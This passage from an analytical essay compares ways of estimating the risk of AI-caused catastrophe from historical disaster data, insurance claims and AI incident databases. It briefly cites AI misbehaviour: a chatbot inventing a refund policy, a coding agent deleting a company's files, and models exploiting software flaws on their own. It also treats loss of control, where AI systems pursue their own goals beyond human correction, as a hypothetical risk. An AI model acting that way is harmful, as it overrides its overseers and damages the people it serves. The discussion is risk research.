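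The Thirty Years' War also reached the top because Grilo corrected for missing records. Grilo assumed, based on a rough guess by Brecke, that the catalogue contains 4% of conflict deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700, which multiplies the war's tolls by about 12. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the world wars.

The choice between mean and median matters even more than the choice of curve. Grilo reports that 102 of his 2023 fits have an R² of at least 99.7%. Their extinction probabilities range from 0 to 15.7% a year, and five exceed 1%, so their mean is at least 0.19% a year, about 15 times Clare's figure. Grilo uses the median because he has no reason to favour particular curves. But if the curves are rival hypotheses with equal probability, the chance of extinction is the mean of their extinction probabilities, as it was for the uncertain fourth process.

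Equal probabilities aren't credible either. A software library's list of curves isn't a list of plausible theories of war, and humanity's survival counts against the highest estimates. In the 2024 analysis, Grilo points out that a 5% yearly risk would have left almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. A yearly risk of 1 in 8,000 would have left a 93% chance, so survival over those centuries is almost no evidence for or against Clare's estimate. Clauset recommends testing which curves are plausible, then combining those while allowing for uncertainty in their parameters.

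Clare has since accepted that his estimate was too high, but he thinks Grilo's is much too low. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. This estimate includes lasting damage short of extinction.

The worst year in Grilo's 1816–2014 data would have to be about 330 times as deadly to cause extinction, and there are no observations between those two levels. Knowledge of how wars escalate could help fill that gap, but Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that political scientists study why wars start and have largely neglected why some become so large. At the time, he was in Oslo with a group of statisticians and social scientists who were spending a year on that question.

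## What follows for base rates of AI-caused catastrophe

No AI system has caused a disaster large enough for Steinhardt's list, so anyone who estimates the chance of one has to use data from other events or rely on judgment. Steinhardt uses his pooled line to estimate a 5% chance that some disaster will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then adds 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgment.

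The 5% assumes that wars, famines and epidemics will keep producing such disasters at the pooled historical rate. Steinhardt supports the other 10 percentage points by comparing AI with the mechanisms behind past disasters. The worst of these either began on a global scale, as changes in climate do, or had a way to reach it, such as self-replication or human coordination. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and coordinate with one another. He also argues for a lower estimate because no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe of this size.

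Ten percentage points over 25 years is about 0.004 events a year, twice the rate he gives for all other causes together. Correcting an overestimate in the pooled tail could therefore remove at most a third of his 15%. The slope of the events after 1500 implies one such disaster in 20,000 years. At that rate, the 5% for other causes would shrink to about 0.1%, and the total would still be about 10%.

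In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.4%. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a base rate for natural plagues of about 25% a century, based on centuries of data. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Even human survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which estimate was better, since it would favour the lower one by only 1.03 to one.

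In a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together people worried about AI and skeptics, and asked them to find questions that could narrow their disagreement. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they expected one of the best questions they found to narrow that gap by only about one point by 2030. They were closer on whether AI will cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years, with a median of 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the worried group. A historical base rate can't do much to narrow the 20-point gap, because no list of past disasters contains a human extinction or an AI catastrophe.

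### Borrowed tails

Insurers also have few large events to study. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate how often a cyber event might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The insurance claims they used, from 2020–2024, included only four events that cost $1 billion or more, too few to fit a curve. They therefore assumed that these "cats" follow the same power law as "kittens", their term for smaller events with at least two victims. They used a language model to help find over 150 kittens in the claims. They measured an event's size by its number of victim organisations, weighted to correct for years with fewer claims, because the claims don't show the full economic loss.

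The fit gives α = 0.74 (1.74 as a density exponent), and the power law passes the goodness-of-fit test with p = 0.52. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off fit slightly better, but not significantly. Henderson and his co-authors extrapolate the power law to estimate that an event 100 times as large as the MOVEit data breach, the biggest in their sample, happens every 206 years on average. They put the loss from such an event at about $200 billion, which they think the insurance market could absorb.

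The evidence that cats and kittens belong together is weak. All four cats are among the ten events with the most victims, but this mainly shows that events with more victims tend to cause larger losses. The cats also have different causes. A faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage, while a ransomware group attacked Change Healthcare. A pool of a few thin-tailed processes could easily pass the same test on a list this short.

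The rate of large events hasn't been steady either. The fitted line implies an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, a separate record of cyber catastrophes contains nine such events in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the losses in that record date from 1998–2004, and that the number of victims is only loosely related to losses. If losses grow as the number of victims to the power k, the exponent for losses is 0.74/k. Henderson and colleagues also cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, which would make k less than 1 and give losses a thinner tail than victims.

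The 206 years is also an average over 10,000 refitted curves, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right should average the yearly rates instead, which always gives a shorter interval. The published average of 906 years for an event 1,000 times the size of MOVEit looks like a mistake. If the curves were pure power laws, the averages for events 100 and 250 times the size of MOVEit would imply more than 1,600 years.

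*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested a similar extrapolation from small to large on language models, and it failed. Wang had 21 models answer 10,000 questions and scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. He fitted the tail to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The prediction was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and no prediction was too high by that much. The slope was about the same for both sets, but hard questions raised the whole curve. The kind of error also changed with severity. Most mild errors were failures to retrieve a fact, whereas the most typical severe error was fabrication.

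For AI systems without a record of failures, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process. If an AI-driven robot replaces an older machine in a warehouse, the analyst starts with the delays of the older machine and adds a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

S_AI(x) = (1 − ε)·S_old(x) + ε·S_extreme(x).

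This assumes the AI system otherwise fails like the machine it replaces. Perrier offers no failure data to support this, only a simulated supply chain with forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. When AI takes over all three stages, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases rises from 50 to 63 in one simulation and from 130 to 211 in another. Those increases follow from the chance of extreme failure he assumed, which is 2% for picking.

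People can easily misjudge a tail they haven't observed. For forecasting, Perrier intends to add rare, very large errors to ordinary ones with a standard deviation of 10. But the distribution he chooses for the rare errors has an average of only 3.7, so most of them are smaller than a typical ordinary error.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a large group of insurers and AI researchers, makes a weaker claim. It argues that losses from AI agents, systems that take actions with little human oversight, could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the largest risks. Its main evidence is that the worst incidents keep getting worse. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The paper also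 cites Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own.

A rising maximum is weak evidence of a changing tail, because more incidents tend to produce a larger maximum even if the tail stays the same. According to an index in the same report, the number of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. If four times as many incidents are drawn from an unchanged power law with α = 1, the typical maximum is also four times as large. The argument also pools very different risks. Trout and his co-authors treat AI agents as one risk category for most purposes, although they acknowledge that a coding agent that deletes a company's files is nothing like a voice agent that gives bad financial advice.

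The tail matters to an insurer because it determines whether pooling policies reduces the risk of a large average loss. If losses are independent and have the same power-law tail with exponent α, the chance that the average loss on n policies exceeds a large x is about n^(1−α)·S(x), where S(x) is the chance that a single policy's loss exceeds x. With α above 1, adding policies makes such an average loss less likely. With α = 0.74, as in the cyber data, a portfolio of 100 policies is about 3.3 times as likely as a single policy to have an average loss above x.

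### Three ways AI could change the yearly rate

AI can increase the yearly rate of large events, the sum of r_i·S_i(x), by making an existing kind of disaster more frequent, making it larger, or adding a new kind. The historical record is least useful for new kinds.

If AI lets more people attempt cyberattacks but doesn't change what an attack can do, the rate r_i rises and S_i stays the same. Claims data like those of Henderson and his colleagues can supply the starting rate and the distribution of losses up to a few billion dollars. They can't show how much AI will increase the rate of successful attacks, which also depends on how well defenders use AI. They also provide no information about death tolls, because no cyberattack has come close to killing 0.1% of humanity.

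Additional attacks may also not remain separate events. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of business deployments of AI depend on three model providers, so a single flaw could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An insurer would have to treat these losses as one very large event, which changes S_i as well as r_i.

**Larger events.** Suppose AI helps someone design a pathogen that kills s times as many people as a natural one would. S_i(x) then becomes S_i(x/s). We can estimate the rate and sizes of natural epidemics from the history of plagues, but we can't estimate s from it. That history may also reflect limits that don't apply to engineered diseases. Steinhardt notes that a natural pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of new ones to infect, whereas a designer could choose features that evolution wouldn't favour.

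Experiments can give some information about s, but it goes out of date. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND study in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The models have improved greatly since then, and the study didn't test whether anyone could carry out a plan.

A pooled power law does not distinguish an increase in the frequency of events from an increase in their size. If its exponent is α, multiplying the frequency by k has the same effect as multiplying every size by k^(1/α). For α = 1, twice as many disasters and disasters twice as large give the same curve. If the individual processes are thin-tailed, however, doubling the sizes raises the rate of the largest disasters far more than doubling the frequency does. A forecaster who relies on the pooled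 power law therefore cannot tell that engineered epidemics might deserve more attention than frequent cyberattacks.

Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them, would be a new kind of catastrophe. It would add a term r_new·S_new(x), but there are no past events from which to estimate either the rate r_new or the size distribution S_new(x). If the rate is constant, T years without an event rule out rates above 3/T at the 95% level. Three years of widely used AI agents without such an event would rule out only rates above one a year, and that limit wouldn't apply to more capable future systems.

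Steinhardt uses other species as a second reference class. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years, or a chance of 1 in 40,000 over 25 years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when humans spread across the world, about a third of mammal species died out, which is still only about a 1 in 4,000 chance per species over 25 years. But these averages cover tens of thousands of years and many species that humans had not yet reached, so they give little guidance about a threat that could arrive within decades.

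Theory doesn't establish the shape of the missing tail either. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models an AI system that stays safe until some control parameter, such as computing power, passes a critical value, and then jumps to a harmful state. Perrier concludes that the losses have a tail like a power law, but this conclusion depends on further assumptions about the parameter and the jump.

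In Perrier's main example, the harm grows with the distance past the threshold. If loss is proportional to that distance to the power k, a loss above x requires a distance proportional to x^(1/k), so the tail depends on how the distances are distributed. If they are exponentially distributed and k = 2, S falls roughly as e^(−√x), a stretched exponential. The losses follow a power law only if the distances do. Perrier's theorem also covers a case that would produce a power law, but in that case a system that barely crosses the threshold does more damage than one that goes far past it.

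### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a pooled line and a cause-by-cause sum can diverge. They are not estimates of AI risk.

Suppose that without AI there are 20 disasters per 1,000 years that kill more than 1% of humanity. Ten are famines, whose death tolls exceed 1% by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Six are wars, which exceed it by an average of 2 points, and four are epidemics, which exceed it by an average of 12. Within each cause, the excess follows an exponential distribution. Between 1% and 10%, the total number of disasters above a given size stays within 15% of a power law with α = 1, so a historian with a short list of disasters would see the same power law that Steinhardt saw.

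We can model AI's effect by changing one term at a time. The forecaster who pools different kinds of catastrophe counts all events above 1% and assumes that a tenth of them exceed 10% and a fiftieth exceed 50%.

| Change | Events above 1% per 1,000 years | Above 10%, pooled line | Above 10%, by cause | Above 50%, pooled line | Above 50%, by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
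| Attacks on food supplies add 20 disasters with the same sizes as famines | 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Engineering doubles the average excess of epidemics | 20 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Loss of control adds two disasters with an average excess of 40 points | 22 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

If attacks on food supplies become more common, the pooled line is too high by a factor of two above 10% and a factor of 12 above 50%. The additional disasters are all small, but the forecaster sees twice as many disasters and assumes that twice as many will be enormous. If engineered epidemics or loss of control become more common instead, the true rates are 30% to 60% higher than the line.

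Two mistakes partly cancel above 50%, which makes the errors there smaller. Even without AI, the line overstates the rate of these disasters about sixfold, because no historical process in the example is large enough to continue it. AI then adds very large events that the line doesn't account for. Engineering raises the rate of disasters above 50% almost eightfold, but the pooled forecast doesn't change.

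The cause-by-cause sum also depends on assumptions that the record can't confirm. If epidemics followed a power law with Corral's exponent of 0.34, cut off at the whole population, the rate above 50% without AI would be 0.28 instead of 0.07. Corral's exponent comes mostly from much smaller epidemics, so it may not apply here. But Steinhardt's strict set has only four or five epidemics, too few to rule out either figure.

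### AI incidents as a pool

Databases of AI incidents record harm from AI itself, but they are pools as well. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyse the AI Incident Tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026:

| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
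| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

A voice-cloning fraud, a biased hiring tool and a self-driving car crash have no common unit of size. The tracker therefore rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. These ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has defined how much worse.

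Estimating an exponent requires knowing how much the loss grows with each step on the scale, which the ratings don't show. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. This drop would correspond to an α of about 0.5 if each step meant a tenfold larger loss, and about 1.8 if each step only doubled the loss. A power law with no upper limit has an infinite mean at 0.5 and a finite mean at 1.8, and the ratings fit both equally well. They can't give an exponent for death tolls either, since most of these incidents killed nobody.

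Even a method designed for ordinal ratings can mislead. Giudici and his co-authors count the incidents at each severity level and measure how unevenly they are spread. Environmental harm is the most concentrated category, at 0.4612 on their main index, and they suggest that such categories may need a closer look. But the index reaches 0.4619 when every incident has the same rating, and environmental harm also has the lowest score on their separate severity measure. Nearly all the environmental incidents must therefore have the lowest positive rating, so the high concentration reflects how little serious environmental harm the tracker contains.

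Changing the number of severity levels can also alter the results. When Wang merged the nine levels of his scale into five, the new ranking of models by tail slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. The tracker has only five positive levels.

The number of incidents is as hard to interpret as their severity. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that such counts mix three quantities, which amount to

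reported incidents = amount of use × harmful incidents per use × share reported.

A rise in reports can come from any of them. In the index of Trout and colleagues, incidents doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over two years, incidents per use fell by about 80%, but the total number of incidents quadrupled, and r_i depends on the total. Trout and colleagues warn that the index is fragile because it combines so many different kinds of incident.

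Selective reporting also distorts the tail. Abraham and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, relies on media reports and so misses many minor events. If the chance of a report grows as x^b over some range of sizes x, the observed exponent in that range is α − b. For example, if true losses had α = 1.5 and the chance of a report grew with the square root of the loss, the observed exponent would be 1.

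Separating incidents by type helps when someone also measures how much people use the technology. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and the miles they drive, which gives a collision rate per mile. The media-based database is a poor substitute because it has only 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in more than half of the months, and reports arrive 170 days late on average. Abraham and her colleagues conclude that statistical models alone can't determine the state of a risk from such data, and recommend expert panels that use the models as an aid.

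For other harms, even a rough measure of use is hard to find. One estimate of how many people have tools for making deepfakes is based on the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given the main projects, with each star's weight halving every two years. A better count of deepfake fraud would help banks, but neither it nor a collision rate would show how often AI might cause a pandemic.

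### The case for a broad class

Someone who rejects the pooled line still needs another way to estimate the risk. Without a record of AI catastrophes, the alternative is usually a story about how one might happen, and Steinhardt distrusts that kind of forecast. A broad class gives a starting figure that doesn't depend on which story is most vivid. It also makes the size of the adjustment visible, since Steinhardt's 10 points for AI are twice his figure for everything else.

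Splitting catastrophes by kind leaves more to the forecaster's judgment. A pooled line needs two numbers, a rate and a slope, while the illustrative calculation needed six for the past alone, plus a decision about what AI would change. The estimates also become less precise. Steinhardt's 17 strict events give the overall rate to within about 24%, but the four or five epidemics among them give the epidemic rate only to within 45% to 50%. A forecaster who already fears AI, or already dismisses the danger, could choose figures within those margins to support that view.

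There is also a statistical argument for treating AI as another member of the class. When a cause has no data of its own, a hierarchical model treats it as a random draw from the population of causes. The forecast then combines the average of the known causes with the spread between them. Applying this model to AI requires the forecaster to assume, before seeing any evidence about AI, that it is exchangeable with war, famine and disease.

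Including the spread of exponents across causes makes the tail heavier than using a single average exponent. Suppose the exponent for a new cause is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. Of its events above 1% of humanity, about 14% would exceed 10% and 5% would exceed half, compared with 10% and 2% for a single exponent of 1. Steinhardt's list has only five causes, two of them with six events or fewer, so it provides little evidence about how wide the spread should be.

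Choosing a broad class still takes judgment. A forecaster could pool major technologies instead of disasters. None of them has killed a tenth of humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats all probabilities as equally likely, gives the next technology a 1/(n + 2) chance of doing so after n technologies that haven't. That chance is 4.5% with 20 earlier technologies and 0.5% with 200, so the answer depends on whether the forecaster counts only inventions as important as electricity or also includes smaller ones such as the fax machine.

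Carpenter and colleagues think any estimate based only on past events will miss the most important risks. They call the tendency to infer future dangers only from those already experienced the Lucretius problem. In their proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The teams then repeat the process to uncover more of the possible disasters. Keeping the teams independent is meant to stop the writers from making their own scenarios look likely.

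Their model is the exercise that the US Treasury sets for insurers under its terrorism programme. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The probability of that exact attack is close to zero, but the detail lets insurers work out what such an attack would cost. This gives information about S_i that no list of past attacks contains. The value of r_i has to come from judgment about the family of similar attacks.

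This approach addresses the gap that the pooled line leaves, but it puts no limit on the total probability. A team can always add another scenario, and a thousand non-overlapping scenarios with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each add up to 10%. A pooled rate can serve as a check. If the scenarios implied 0.04 AI catastrophes a year that each kill a tenth of humanity, AI would have to be 20 times as dangerous as all the causes on Steinhardt's list together. That might be true, but the underwriters would need to explain why.
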